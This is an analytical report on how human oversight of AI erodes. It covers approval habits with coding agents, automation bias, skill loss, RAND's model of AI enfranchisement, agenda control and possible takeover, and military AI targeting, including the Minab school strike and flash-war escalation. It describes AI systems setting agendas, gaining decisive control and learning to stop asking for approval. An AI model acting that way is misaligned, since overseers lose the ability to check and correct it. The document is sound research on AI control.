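Programmers who use AI agents provide the best data on what people do outside the laboratory. Claude Code used to ask for permission by default before it ran a command, and Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of these requests. Most commands are harmless, so the high approval rate doesn't prove that users were careless. Anthropic therefore had 1,053 paid testers use the agent and replaced one request in each session with a request to run a plainly dangerous command.

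Only 13.6% of the testers refused the command. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic's AI check blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic sells the product, so it has an interest in the result. The testers were also working on practice projects, and programmers may take more care with their own code. But the stakes were equally low throughout a session, so they explain the low average refusal rate better than they explain the decline.

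In August 2026, Anthropic began replacing permission requests with the AI check by default. Business customers who used the check completed about 25% more batches of code changes than those who did not. Some of that difference may come from which customers chose to use it, but a manager who sees the figure has a reason to drop human sign-off.

Users also delegate more as they gain experience. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* summarizes an earlier Anthropic study of millions of interactions. New users approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in 9% of its turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to stepping in when something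 goes wrong.

*SWE-chat* (2026) supports that interpretation. Users in its collection of real coding sessions interrupted Claude Code or objected to its work after about half of their prompts, so they were clearly paying attention. But most of the objections came after the agent had finished, which means users were checking results more than approving actions. Checking afterward is often fine for software, because a programmer can restore yesterday's version, but a bank that discovers a bad payment the next morning may not be able to recover the money.

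People also seem to supervise agents less on harder tasks. In the Anthropic study, some form of human oversight covered 87% of agents' actions on simple tasks, such as editing a line of code, but 67% on complex ones, such as writing a compiler. One programmer interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) often approved requests without much thought when "in a rush to deliver something", and another felt that watching an agent closely defeats the purpose of having one. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) found that with 5 of 30 agents, users could not easily step in until the agent had finished.

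Users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code showed them before it started work, which is the most encouraging figure in Anthropic's data. They may be sensibly ignoring small decisions to concentrate on large ones, like a ship's captain who lets a computer aim the guns. This preserves effective control if the agent's later actions follow the plan and the user can tell when they don't.

### Judging by results

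People who can't follow a system's reasoning can still judge it by its results, as the investors and officers in Christiano's story do and as most patients judge their dentists. This requires results that arrive soon, are easy to interpret, and clearly come from the decision being judged.

In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested how feedback affects people's trust in AI advice. Participants answered questions about science, logic and probability, then discussed five of them with a chatbot that argued for a particular answer. Some chatbots were always right and others always wrong. When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, they accepted 67% of the reliable chatbots' advice and 21% of the unreliable chatbots' advice. When they weren't told the correct answers, several minutes of conversation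 didn't help them judge which chatbots to trust, and they accepted 38% of the reliable advice and 48% of the unreliable advice.

Even quick feedback did not always stop people from relying on an unreliable chatbot. In the first experiment, participants who had just seen a chatbot get four questions wrong still adopted its fifth answer 61% of the time, on a question they had been unsure about. They could tell that the chatbot was often wrong, but not whether it was mistaken or had instructions to mislead them.

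The results of real decisions usually take longer to arrive and are harder to interpret than the answer to a quiz question. Hundreds of American hospitals used a commercial program to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, before anyone had independently evaluated it. When researchers examined 38,455 hospital stays, they found that the program missed two-thirds of cases and that 88% of its alarms were false. The doctors had not noticed how badly it performed. Sánchez points out that they see alarms one patient at a time and can't judge a pattern across thousands. The evaluation showed that hospitals could have judged the program by its results if someone had collected them earlier.

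Sometimes results look good because people are measuring the wrong thing. One program chose American patients for extra care by predicting their medical costs, and it predicted costs well. But hospitals spent less on Black patients than on equally sick white patients, so the program underestimated how ill Black patients were. In a simulation that selected patients by illness instead of cost, the Black share of those selected rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

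Checking decisions becomes even harder when software is replaced faster than its results come in. If a loan takes a year to go bad and the bank replaces its software every month, the bank only has evidence about defaults for software it stopped using about a year ago. Those results may still be informative if each version resembles the last, but the bank can't tell whether it does from the results alone. The bank could keep each version longer, but it would then fall behind a rival that updates faster.

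### Losing the skills to take the work back

People who discover that an AI system is failing can switch it off only if someone else can do its work. Suppose a bank had 250 people reviewing loan applications and kept ten after installing an AI system to do the reviews. If the system fails, the ten can handle only 4% of the applications, and the bank must either stop lending to most of its customers or keep using a system it no longer trusts.

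The remaining experts may also be out of practice. Sánchez found only one direct study of this in medicine. It compared 1,443 colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors in Poland performed without AI in the three months before and the three months after their clinics introduced an AI detection tool. The share in which they found precancerous growths fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The doctors may have come to rely on the tool, but the study was not randomized, so a change in patients or season could also explain the drop.

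AI tools may also keep future experts from learning the skills needed to check decisions. *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* found that AI suggestions helped less experienced doctors diagnose rare blood diseases but did not help specialists. A hospital therefore gains most by giving the tool to doctors who are still learning, and some of them may never learn to make these diagnoses without it.

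*AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) models this process for a whole society. In the model, a good decision needs both general knowledge that a community shares and knowledge of the particular situation. AI agents give people less reason to learn, even though their learning maintains the shared knowledge. According to the MIT Stone Center's summary, moderately accurate AI can leave people better off, whereas very accurate AI can do more harm than good, and shared knowledge has a tipping point. This result is theoretical, and nobody has yet observed it, but it implies that making AI more accurate would not solve the problem.

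Losing a skill matters only if people may need it again. Few people regret being unable to shoe a horse, for example. An organisation that wants to keep a skill can schedule regular practice without AI, but it then pays for slower work that its rivals have stopped doing.

### A committee with AI members

Each of these changes can look reasonable when it happens, so it would help to measure how far they have gone. Moon and Boudreaux (2026) propose a way to do this in *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, a paper for RAND, an American research organisation. They start from social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups make decisions. A coalition is decisive if its members can settle a choice by agreeing, whatever everyone else wants. It is minimal if the loss of any one member would end that power.

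A committee of five people that decides by majority vote has ten minimal decisive coalitions, one for each possible group of three members. At first, all ten contain only people. Moon and Boudreaux track how decisive coalitions are distributed, how large the minimal ones are, and who belongs to them.

People can lose influence if AI systems become committee members, which is called AI enfranchisement in the model. The table shows what happens if the committee keeps its five people and adds AI members with equal votes.

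| AI members | Votes needed | Minimal coalitions | Only people | Only AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| 2 | 4 | 35 | 5 | 0 |
| 4 | 5 | 126 | 1 | 0 |
| 6 | 6 | 462 | 0 | 1 |

When five people vote alongside four AI members, the people can win without AI support only if all five agree. With six AI members, they can't win without it. Only one of the 462 possible six-member majorities is made up entirely of AI members, but it matters more than its small share of the total if the six are copies of one model and nearly always vote together.

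People can also lose their seats. The model's term for this is disenfranchisement. If the committee shrinks from five people to three, it takes only two votes, not three, to settle a question, and the two people who lost their seats no longer have a say.

The third route, agenda control, leaves the committee and its voting rules unchanged. Suppose an AI system reads 100 proposals and forwards three. The five members still vote, but they can't choose any of the other 97 and may not know they exist. An AI system can also determine the result by setting the order of votes. Say two members prefer A to B to C, two prefer B to C to A, and one prefers C to A to B. Majorities then prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. If the committee votes on two of the options and then compares the winner with the third, the third always wins.

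The model's end state is a single minimal coalition that decides everything. In RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Boudreaux describes this as a state in which AI systems are in control. He argues that it could be irreversible because the systems would have to agree to give power back, people might have lost the necessary skills, and removing AI from so many institutions would be costly. But the mathematical condition measures only how concentrated power is, not who holds it, so a committee that shrinks to one human chair also meets it.

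Boudreaux suggests tracking how often people override AI recommendations, how much time they have to decide, and how broad the AI's authority is. A falling override rate can mean that people are checking less carefully or that the system has improved. An organisation can distinguish the two by planting known errors among the recommendations and counting how many its reviewers catch, an approach illustrated by Anthropic's test with dangerous commands.

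### Where checking still works

People sometimes do better with machines than alone. The best evidence is a Swedish trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to breast screening with AI support or to the standard reading by two radiologists. Sánchez reports that with AI support, radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women instead of 5.0, with 44% less reading work. Cancers found between screenings were no more common than in the standard group. Sánchez suggests that AI helps in such tasks because it points to a spot on an image, which a radiologist can inspect with little effort. A reviewer checking a complete diagnosis would need to repeat most of the reasoning.

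In one trial, 50 doctors worked through complex written cases. Those who could consult GPT-4, now an old model, scored 76%, and those without it scored 74%. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. If the doctors relied on GPT-4 too little, a rule that a person must decide could make decisions worse as well as slower. Even an organisation that cared only about its patients would then have a reason to drop that rule.

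In oversight by exception, the machine handles routine cases and refers unusual or dangerous ones to a person, to save human attention for the decisions that need it. Anthropic's check hands approval back to the user after it blocks three actions in a row or twenty in a session. *Hedwig* (2026) describes a coding agent that learns from a user's responses when to ask and when to proceed. This would spare people many pointless interruptions, but the agent may learn to stop asking if the user approves everything out of habit. Oversight by exception also depends on the machine recognizing difficult cases, so people still need to check a sample of those it classifies as routine.

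Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems, such as those for hiring and credit scoring, so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, override its output and stop it. This comes closer to requiring effective control than a rule that a human must sign off. But the article doesn't limit how many decisions one person may oversee, and the trial with trained doctors suggests that awareness of automation bias may not be enough.

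The duty also doesn't apply yet. An amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 moved the start date for stand-alone high-risk systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to the Luxembourg industry federation FEDIL. For AI built into regulated products, Data Protection Report (2026) gives a start date of 2 August 2028. The delay allows time to write technical standards, which could specify how much time and information a reviewer needs. Systems used only for military purposes are exempt from the act.

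## Faster targeting and planning in war

The EU's AI Act exempts purely military systems, so armed forces write most of their own rules on delegating decisions to AI, within the laws of war. Many of the officers who write these rules have learned that the faster side wins.

In ARI's policy report *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), the case for military AI rests largely on getting from observation to action before the enemy does. That idea owes much to John Boyd, a US Air Force colonel and fighter pilot who described combat as a loop of four steps. A pilot observes the other aircraft, orients himself by working out what its movements mean, decides what to do and acts. Officers call this the OODA loop, after the steps' initials. Each action changes the situation, so the loop starts again. If the pilot gets through it faster than his opponent, the opponent keeps responding to a situation that no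 longer exists.

*On Hyperwar* (2017), by the retired US Marine general John Allen and the AI entrepreneur Amir Husain, describes an extreme form of fighting, "hyperwar", in which people take almost no part in decisions and each cycle of decision and action takes almost no time. Elsa Kania's *Battlefield Singularity* (2017) reports that some Chinese military thinkers expected a similar "singularity", when combat moves too fast for human minds to follow. Each country can read what the other publishes, which gives both a reason to fear being slow, though such writing doesn't prove that either plans to remove its officers from decisions.

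James Johnson, a scholar of military strategy, objected to this way of using Boyd in *Automating the OODA Loop in the Age of Intelligent Machines* (2022). Boyd cared most about orientation, in which a commander uses experience and knowledge of the enemy to make sense of what she sees. Johnson argued that this takes human judgement, which faster processing does not supply. For example, software may detect within a second that forty trucks have left a base. Whether the trucks are attacking, fleeing or bluffing depends on what the enemy's leaders want, which more images may not reveal.

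Johnson's objection matters much more in choosing what to attack than when a missile is two minutes away and its meaning is obvious. Summers (2026), in *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain*, explains that British targeting doctrine divides this choice between a legal adviser, who considers whether the force could lawfully strike, and a policy adviser, who considers whether it should. A lawful strike might still split an alliance, or anger a village whose people had been passing on intelligence. Summers thinks Western forces can't keep their present form of oversight at machine speed, so he wants them to redesign it and agree now on which judgements humans should keep making.

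### Why the Pentagon thinks speed wins

On 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth sent the US military a memo setting out a new AI strategy (Department of War, 2026). He wrote that military AI would be a race for the foreseeable future and "therefore speed wins". He told the Department of War, as the Pentagon now calls itself, to "weaponize learning speed" and wrote that the dangers of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

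In terms of the delegation game, Hegseth was asserting that sV is greater than pD for the whole department. That inequality may hold for a program that sorts supply requests but not for one that selects targets. The memo contains no estimate of either risk and no definition of "alignment".

Hegseth gave detailed instructions for going faster and set up seven "pace-setting projects". One is to build AI agents for every stage of war, "from campaign planning to kill chain execution" (the kill chain is the series of steps from finding a target to destroying it). Another is to turn intelligence about enemy technology into new weapons in hours instead of years. Every month, officials must report how quickly each project deploys its systems and how long its operational cycles take.

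A new Barrier Removal Board meets monthly and can waive any requirement not set by statute. Hegseth wanted to remove "blockers" in testing, certification, hiring and contracting. Commanders whose exercises make no meaningful use of AI face a review of their funding.

The memo also calls for measuring how much people use AI systems and how much the systems help their missions, but not how long officers have to check a target or how many errors they catch. Officials who must report on speed every month but not on checks have a reason to shorten the checks.

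Hegseth also wanted the military to use the newest commercial models within 30 days of their public release. At that pace, troops may switch to a new model before analysts have worked out how the previous one behaved in combat.

### What the rules require of people

US commanders often promise that a person will make every decision to kill. Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands US forces in the Middle East, said in a briefing that "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot" (Democracy Now!, *Anatomy of an AI Kill Chain*).

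The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023, requires that weapons with some autonomy be designed to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Senior officials must also approve most new weapons that would choose and attack targets by themselves, once before development and again before use. But the directive does not require a person to approve each strike. The reporter Katrina Manson, interviewed by Hendrix (2026) in *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*, said its wording implies something more like supervision.

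Manson described this as current policy in April 2026. In his memo, Hegseth neither mentions nor withdraws the directive, but he orders officials to align all existing AI guidance with the new strategy. The directive is a department policy, so the Pentagon could weaken it without a vote in Congress.

The directive also barely covers software that recommends targets for a person to approve. David Deptula, a retired general who planned the air campaign in the 1991 Gulf War, told Schogol (2026), in *AI is meant to speed up ‘kill chain,’ not control it*, that AI may support the kill chain but should not control it, a distinction he considers critical. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, told Democracy Now! that the distinction is superficial in practice because people under time pressure often approve whatever the machine recommends.

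Another retired general, Ross Coffman, told Schogol that China, Russia, North Korea and Iran all aim to replace people with AI in such decisions. Officers who believe this have less reason to wait, whether or not he is right.

### One target in the Maven Smart System

Palantir built the Maven Smart System, the US military's main targeting software. The system grew out of Project Maven, which began in 2017 as an attempt to search drone video automatically. According to Manson, every US combatant command now uses the system.

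The table shows, step by step, how the system would handle a hypothetical missile launcher parked beside a warehouse. It is based mainly on the description in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026).

| Step | What the software does | What people decide |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Combines satellite and drone images, radar signals and intercepted messages on one map, and marks the launcher | Nothing yet |
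| Nomination | Moves the launcher into a list of possible targets | Whether it belongs there |
| Ranking | Orders the list by military importance | Which kinds of target to ask for |
| Vetting | Displays the stored intelligence | Whether to check that intelligence, which is optional |
| Planning | Suggests a unit, a route and a weapon | Which suggestion to use |
| Strike | Passes on the order | Whether to attack |
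| Assessment | Reads damage reports and produces a new list | Whether to attack again |

Truthdig's *Palantir’s ‘Workflow’ of AI-Directed Death* describes a demonstration in which Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, nominated a target with three mouse clicks. Stanley said that staff had previously moved detections by hand between eight or nine systems. That was slow, but it may have given more people a chance to notice a mistake.

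Manson counted six points at which people used to take part in this process. With Maven, computers replaced them at three and people became supervisors at a fourth, leaving two where people still did the work. Manson reported this in 2023 and 2024, so the count may have fallen since. The commander still makes the final decision to strike, but she receives the location, ranking, weapon and route through the same program. Air Force Times reports that the system also drafts a legal justification for each strike. To have effective control, the commander needs time to examine the original images and records behind the recommendation.

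Most claims about how much labour Maven saves come from the people who use it. A 2024 study by Emelia Probasco of Georgetown University reported that about 20 people in the US Army's XVIII Airborne Corps had matched the output of a targeting cell of some 2,000 people in the 2003 Iraq war. The corps helped to develop Maven, and the comparison counts targets without measuring whether they were the right ones. One of the corps's senior targeting officers estimated that he could approve 80 targets an hour with Maven and 30 without it, which would cut the average time per target from two minutes to 45 seconds.

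Pentagon data published in 2024 showed that Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. In conditions such as bad weather, its accuracy fell below 30%. Palantir has changed the system since, so these figures don't measure how well it worked in 2026. But they show that the military valued Maven's speed before it was as accurate as human analysts.

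### A thousand targets in a day

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, and US forces struck over 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. In a sworn statement, Stanley said the military had used AI to fire over 2,000 munitions at 2,000 separate targets within 96 hours. After three weeks the rate had settled at 300 to 500 targets a day, according to Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) figures in *AI at war* (Pigman, 2026). The White House counted more than 13,000 targets in 38 days, or about 340 a day.

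A thousand targets in 24 hours is an average of one every 86 seconds across the whole force, but an officer could have had longer to review each one. If fifty officers each spent twelve hours that day on reviews, they would have 36 minutes per target. US Central Command, which runs operations in the Middle East, had also reviewed targets before the campaign began, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*.

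The military has not published how long the reviews actually took. Manson said that judging the quality of the decisions would require the military to disclose how long each one took and how many sources supported it. It is also unclear how much of the pace was due to AI. Cooper said that AI tools can do in seconds work that took hours or days, but a large air force with prepared plans can hit many targets without them.

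The speed also probably did not win the war. In April, Manson observed that the United States had not achieved its stated aims despite the huge number of strikes. She cited former defense secretary Jim Mattis's remark that "targetry" is no substitute for strategy. This supports Johnson's point about orientation, since an army can go through the loop thousands of times without learning whether it is attacking the right things.

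### The school in Minab

On the first day of the war, US missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) summarizes a Bloomberg investigation, which found that more than 150 people died, at least 123 of them children. Iranian state media put the toll at 182. The intended target seems to have been a naval base next door.

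The target records were out of date. The school had once been part of the base, but walls separated the two by 2017, and a satellite image from 2018 showed a soccer pitch and playground markings. An analyst noticed the change in 2019 but, according to The Decoder, recorded it in a tool that wasn't linked to the official target database, so the commanders never saw it.

Sources told CNN that the military's databases flagged intelligence on potential targets in Iran as severely out of date, and that senior commanders bypassed these warnings for "expediency" as they rushed to supply targets for the start of the war. Cohen reports in *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* that this contributed directly to the attack on the school.

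There were also few people left to check targets. Hegseth had cut about 90% of the staff who work on preventing civilian harm, and Central Command's team had shrunk from ten people to one. None of these specialists reviewed the Minab site. It is unclear whether anyone carried out the optional vetting, though a former senior intelligence official said it would be unthinkable to skip it on the first day of a campaign.

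Officials' accounts of AI's role in the strike on a school in Minab, Iran, have changed. In March, officials told The New York Times that new technology was unlikely to have caused the mistake and that human error probably had, according to Oman Observer's *U.S. at fault in Strike on School in Iran, Preliminary Inquiry Says*. By September, officials involved in the Pentagon's internal review had told Bloomberg that overreliance on AI contributed. Staff had used Maven to do hours of work on target lists in minutes, and some had expected it to flag old or inconsistent intelligence, which it didn't do at Minab.

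Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. After the strike, it added a feature that rechecks the intelligence behind a target. Both accounts can be true, since people can supply a wrong record and then trust software to catch it. Erfan's headline, which says the Pentagon blamed AI, overstates the findings, which list AI alongside old data and staff cuts.

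All of this information comes from leaks. Central Command has had the inquiry's report since April, and in October the Pentagon planned to withhold it until after the midterm elections, according to Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (2026).

If CNN's sources are right, the Minab strike is a clear case of commanders giving up a check to move faster. It is weaker evidence that machines acted faster than people could understand. The wrong record stayed in a slow, human-run system for years, and a slower campaign using the same database might also have hit the school. Some targeting experts think more automation would have helped, because software could compare each target with public maps and refer any mismatch to a person.

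The Pentagon may not always know when AI has influenced a strike. According to Tech Policy Press' *AI Warfare Is Outpacing Our Ability to Control It*, the Pentagon said it could not determine whether AI had played a part in 2024 strikes in Iraq that reportedly used AI and killed civilians. Without records of when AI was used, a military can't use the results of its strikes to judge how well its AI performs.

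In March, more than 120 House Democrats asked the Pentagon whether AI had selected the school and whether a person had verified the target. The notice for a congressional hearing on 16 September 2026, the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), raised the "erosion of meaningful human control over life-and-death decisions". The five witnesses included staff of Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch and the Carnegie Endowment, but nobody from the Pentagon or Palantir. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that witnesses told Congress human approval may not be enough to ensure control.

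### Drones that finish the attack

In Ukraine, the pressure to delegate comes partly from radio jamming. Ukraine makes about four million drones a year, according to Manson, and Russian jamming can cut the link between a drone and its pilot. Ukrainian engineers have therefore built drones that can complete the last part of an attack alone. The pilot chooses the target, and software keeps the drone on course if the signal fails. Kateryna Bondar of CSIS reported in 2025 that this guidance raised the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20% to 70–80%. A unit using it therefore needs one or two drones per hit instead of five to ten.

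An army would find it very hard to give up such a large advantage. But here it delegates the steering, and a person still chooses the target. Every Ukrainian drone company that spoke to Air Force Times said it leaves the final decision to strike with an operator.

One reason to keep human operators is that automatic targeting still misses too much. Ihor Matviyuk, who runs the drone company Aero Center, said that it catches less than half of the targets because the rest are camouflaged. He also wants an operator to give the command so that civilians don't get hit. Better software would make operators less necessary for finding targets and perhaps for protecting civilians. Matviyuk already favours automatic targeting for large offensives against targets in the open, and he wants drones to need their operators less and less.

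Both armies also get around jamming without delegation by flying drones that trail a long fibre-optic cable, which carries the pilot's commands in place of radio. The cable limits where the drone can go, but it leaves the pilot in control until impact.

### Ten plans in eight seconds

The US Air Force has compared planning software with officers in a series of experiments called DASH. In one 2025 experiment, the software produced ten plans of attack in about eight seconds, while officers took about 16 minutes to produce three. The software was about 400 times as fast per plan. But an Air Force general warned that not all of its plans would have worked.

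The software did better in a later round, DASH-3. The Air Force reported that the software made recommendations up to 90% faster than people did, and that 97% of the best program's solutions were viable. The officers took about 19 minutes, and 48% of their solutions were viable. The comparison is somewhat tilted toward the machines, because it sets the best of several programs against people in general. An exercise may also leave out the kind of false record that led to the missile strike on Minab. But if the result holds up in combat, an army that insists on plans written by people will plan more slowly and produce worse plans.

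People could still approve the plans, but checking them may use up most of the time saved. If an officer needs four minutes to check a plan, she needs 40 minutes to check ten, which is longer than the officers in the first experiment took to write three. She could check only the plan that the software ranks first, but then the software's ranking determines which options she considers.

### Replacing a supplier that sets limits

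Some companies that supply military AI have tried to restrict its use. If competition is as strong as the argument assumes, a military that believes it is in a race can be expected to replace those companies. This has happened twice in Project Maven.

Google was Maven's first AI contractor. In 2018, more than 3,000 of its employees signed a protest letter, and Google let the contract expire and ruled out work on weapons. Palantir took over much of the work, and Maven kept growing. Google dropped its restrictions in 2025, and by April 2026 the Pentagon was again considering it as a supplier for Maven.

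The second company was Anthropic, whose language model Claude became part of Maven in late 2024. Anthropic refused to let the military use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. But Hegseth's January memo called for models without usage limits that might restrict lawful military applications, and it gave officials 180 days to write "any lawful use" into AI contracts. In February, the Pentagon rejected the safeguards Anthropic proposed for its contract. It then designated the company a supply chain risk and signed a contract with OpenAI, according to Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026).

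The Pentagon said that it does not conduct mass surveillance at home and already has a policy on autonomous weapons, so the law and its own rules are enough. This is reasonable in principle, because voters can remove a government but not a software company. But the Pentagon can rewrite its own policy whenever it likes, whereas it needs the supplier's consent to change a limit in a contract.

Anthropic was willing to do other military work. It had moved early into classified networks, and Manson reported that it had entered a Pentagon contest to develop voice-controlled drone swarms, though the Pentagon did not select it.

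The military took longer to replace Claude than to sign a new contract. It used Claude against Iran after the dispute began, and Claude was still part of Maven in early April, while Anthropic and the government fought in court over the designation. In May, Klare wrote that the Pentagon had barred Anthropic from serving the military and had recruited OpenAI and others to replace it.

The Pentagon's decision to drop Anthropic is only partly a test of competition between armies. The reason was not that an enemy was moving faster, and President Trump's attacks on the company as left-wing make it hard to separate strategy from politics. The case does show that one supplier's limits do little to restrain a customer who can go elsewhere. If every leading AI company had insisted on the same two limits, the Pentagon would have had to accept them, use a weaker model or force a company to give way.

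### Is this an arms race?

*As US military goes full speed ahead on AI* (Lee, 2026) reports that Hegseth's memo calls military AI an "arms race" and that he told a Senate committee in spring 2026 that "we absolutely have to stay ahead", naming targeting cycles as one reason. Paul Scharre had objected to such language in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021). Political scientists use the term "arms race" when rivals push each other into unusually rapid increases in military spending. Scharre argued that spending on military AI was far too small to qualify, citing an estimate of $5 billion for the United States in 2020, or about 0.7% of its defence budget.

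That figure is old, and spending was always a poor measure of how much militaries delegate to AI, because software is cheap compared with ships and aircraft. Palantir's contract for Maven is worth $1.3 billion, less than the price of one new destroyer, and the system serves every US combatant command. Scharre himself thought competition could be dangerous without being an arms race, because militaries might cut corners on safety to field a system first, and faster combat might push people out of decisions.

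Armies are also slow to adopt technology. The department that wants new AI models within 30 days still relies on a target database from the 1980s that needs a lot of manual entry, and its replacement is years late. Slow adoption can give people time to keep control, but it protects them only if the checks improve as quickly as the rest of the targeting process. At Minab, the military had sped up target selection before it fixed the records that the selection depended on.

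## Escalation between automated forces, and the attempts to prevent it

Iran's software was not involved in the mistake at Minab, but when both sides automate their forces, a mistake can escalate because each side's machines react to the other's. If an automated patrol boat fires at a false radar echo, the other side's machines may detect the shot and fire back.

Paul Scharre has warned that automated forces could produce a "flash war", a conflict that spirals out of control at machine speed. He took the idea from stock markets, where fast trading programs have sent prices tumbling within minutes, according to *A Million Mistakes a Second* (2018), a summary by CNAS, the think tank where he works.

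### From a false alarm to a war

Two hypothetical countries, A and B, keep automated patrol boats in the same strait. Neither wants a war. Both have programmed their boats to shoot down incoming missiles and fire back at whoever launched them.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 seconds | One of A's boats mistakes a radar echo for a missile |
| 2 seconds | It launches an interceptor |
| 5 seconds | B's boats detect a launch, can't tell an interceptor from an attack, and fire at A's boat |
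| 15 seconds | A's other boats detect a real attack and fire at B's boats |
| 1 minute | B's command software classifies the battle as the start of an offensive and launches missiles at A's port |
| 4 minutes | A duty officer in A's capital reaches the defence minister by telephone |

Only the first step was a malfunction. After that, every system responded to a real launch as its owner intended, so fixing any one of them might not have prevented the war. The two navies couldn't have found the problem by testing, because it arose from how their systems interacted and each kept its software secret. A navy that had stolen its rival's software would have to repeat its tests after the next update.

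The faster automated forces exchange attacks, the less time leaders have to stop an escalation. If each side answers an attack with one 80% as large, a salvo of ten missiles brings eight in return, then about six, and the fighting dies out. If each reply is instead 20% larger than the attack before it, ten missiles bring 12, then about 14, and after 25 moves the salvos would be nearly 100 times as large as the first, provided neither side ran out of missiles. Leaders would have more than three weeks to step in if the sides made one move a day, but only about four minutes if they made one every ten seconds.

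Speed takes away the time people would need to notice that k is above 1 and order their forces to hold back. It doesn't by itself turn a shrinking fight into a growing one, but it may push k up, because a system that must respond before it's clear what a launch means has to treat it as the worst case.

False alarms also become more likely as the number of decisions grows. If each navy's software classifies 10,000 encounters a day and mistakes one in a million for an attack, the strait will have a false alarm every 50 days on average. Human crews with the same error rate, judging only 100 encounters a day on each side, would have one about every 14 years.

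Two AI systems can also create a crisis before anyone fires by reacting to each other's moves. In *The Politics of Speed*, Tshilidzi Marwala of the United Nations University describes an AI system that puts the chance of enemy aggression at 70% and moves its side's forces into a defensive position. The enemy's system takes this as a sign of attack and responds, which seems to confirm the original forecast.

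The error is double counting. Suppose a system estimates a 10% chance of an attack, then detects the rival's forces going on alert, which it estimates is four times as likely before an attack as at other times. By Bayes' rule, its estimate should rise to 31%, and two more such observations would raise it to 64% and then 88%. But if the rival is only reacting to the first side's own alerts, its behaviour is no evidence of a planned attack, and the estimate should stay at 10%. Human analysts make this mistake too, but there are usually days for a diplomat to ask the other side what it is doing.

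### Where the comparison with markets fails

A stock exchange can halt trading in a share whose price moves too quickly, but Scharre pointed out that battlefields have no such circuit breaker. The exchange sees every order, has authority over every trader, and can cancel some trades afterward, while the sinking of a ship can't be undone. An outside power trying to halt a battle would need both sides to obey at the same moment, and the side that had just been hit would have a reason to fire again.

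Automated war is safer than automated trading in one respect, because ships and missiles take time to move. A cruise missile flying at 900 kilometres an hour needs 20 minutes to cover 300 kilometres. Armies also run out of ammunition, and most of their forces are not within range of the enemy on any given day. A flash war is therefore most plausible where automated forces already face each other at close quarters, as in a disputed strait, and it may end there once the boats have sunk one another. To grow, it has to draw in more distant forces, which gives people another chance to intervene unless those forces are also automated.

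Replacing crews with machines can even make restraint easier. In June 2019, Iran shot down an American surveillance drone. President Trump approved strikes and then called them off, saying that killing about 150 people would be out of proportion to the loss of a drone. He would have been under much more pressure to retaliate if the aircraft had carried a crew. But he could call off the strikes only because they depended on his decision.

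### Cyber conflict

Computer networks have the least physical delay of any battlefield. In January 2003, the Slammer worm, a program that spread itself without human direction, initially doubled the number of computers it had infected every 8.5 seconds and reached most of the vulnerable ones within ten minutes. A defender who needed a person to approve each response would have lost the network before anyone could decide what to do.

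The risk of an automatic response depends on what the software does. Software that disconnects an infected computer acts only on its owner's network, so a false alarm means some lost work. Striking back requires identifying the attacker, and attackers routinely work through computers in other countries. Edward Snowden, the former US intelligence contractor, told *Wired* in 2014 that the National Security Agency was developing a program that could strike back automatically, and he objected that it might hit an innocent country. A third party that wanted two rivals to fight could exploit automatic retaliation by attacking one through the other's computers.

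Another danger comes more from secrecy than from speed, because an attacker can hide inside a network for a long time. Rendall and colleagues warn that a country might enter a confrontation without knowing that a rival has already compromised its systems, and so overestimate its chances.

A cyber flash war is probably less likely than the speed of the networks suggests, though. Breaking into a well-defended system often takes months of preparation, so a country can strike back in seconds only at targets it has already penetrated. Victims can restore many systems from backups. And governments have mostly answered cyberattacks with sanctions, criminal charges and more hacking, not missiles. No one knows whether that restraint would last if software chose the response, which is a good reason to confine automated cyber defence to the defender's own network.

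### Threats that nobody can call off

Automation might also prevent some wars. The Lowy Institute's *Speed over judgement is winning the AI arms race* (2026) recounts a thought experiment by Michael Horowitz, a political scientist and former Pentagon official. In the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, US ships blockaded Cuba to stop the Soviet Union from delivering more weapons. Horowitz asks what would have happened if the ships had been autonomous and programmed to fire at any vessel that crossed the blockade line.

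A human captain might hesitate to start a nuclear war, and the Soviets could gamble on that. If Soviet leaders knew they faced a machine that wouldn't hesitate, the decision between war and peace would be theirs alone, and they would have a strong reason to turn their ships around.

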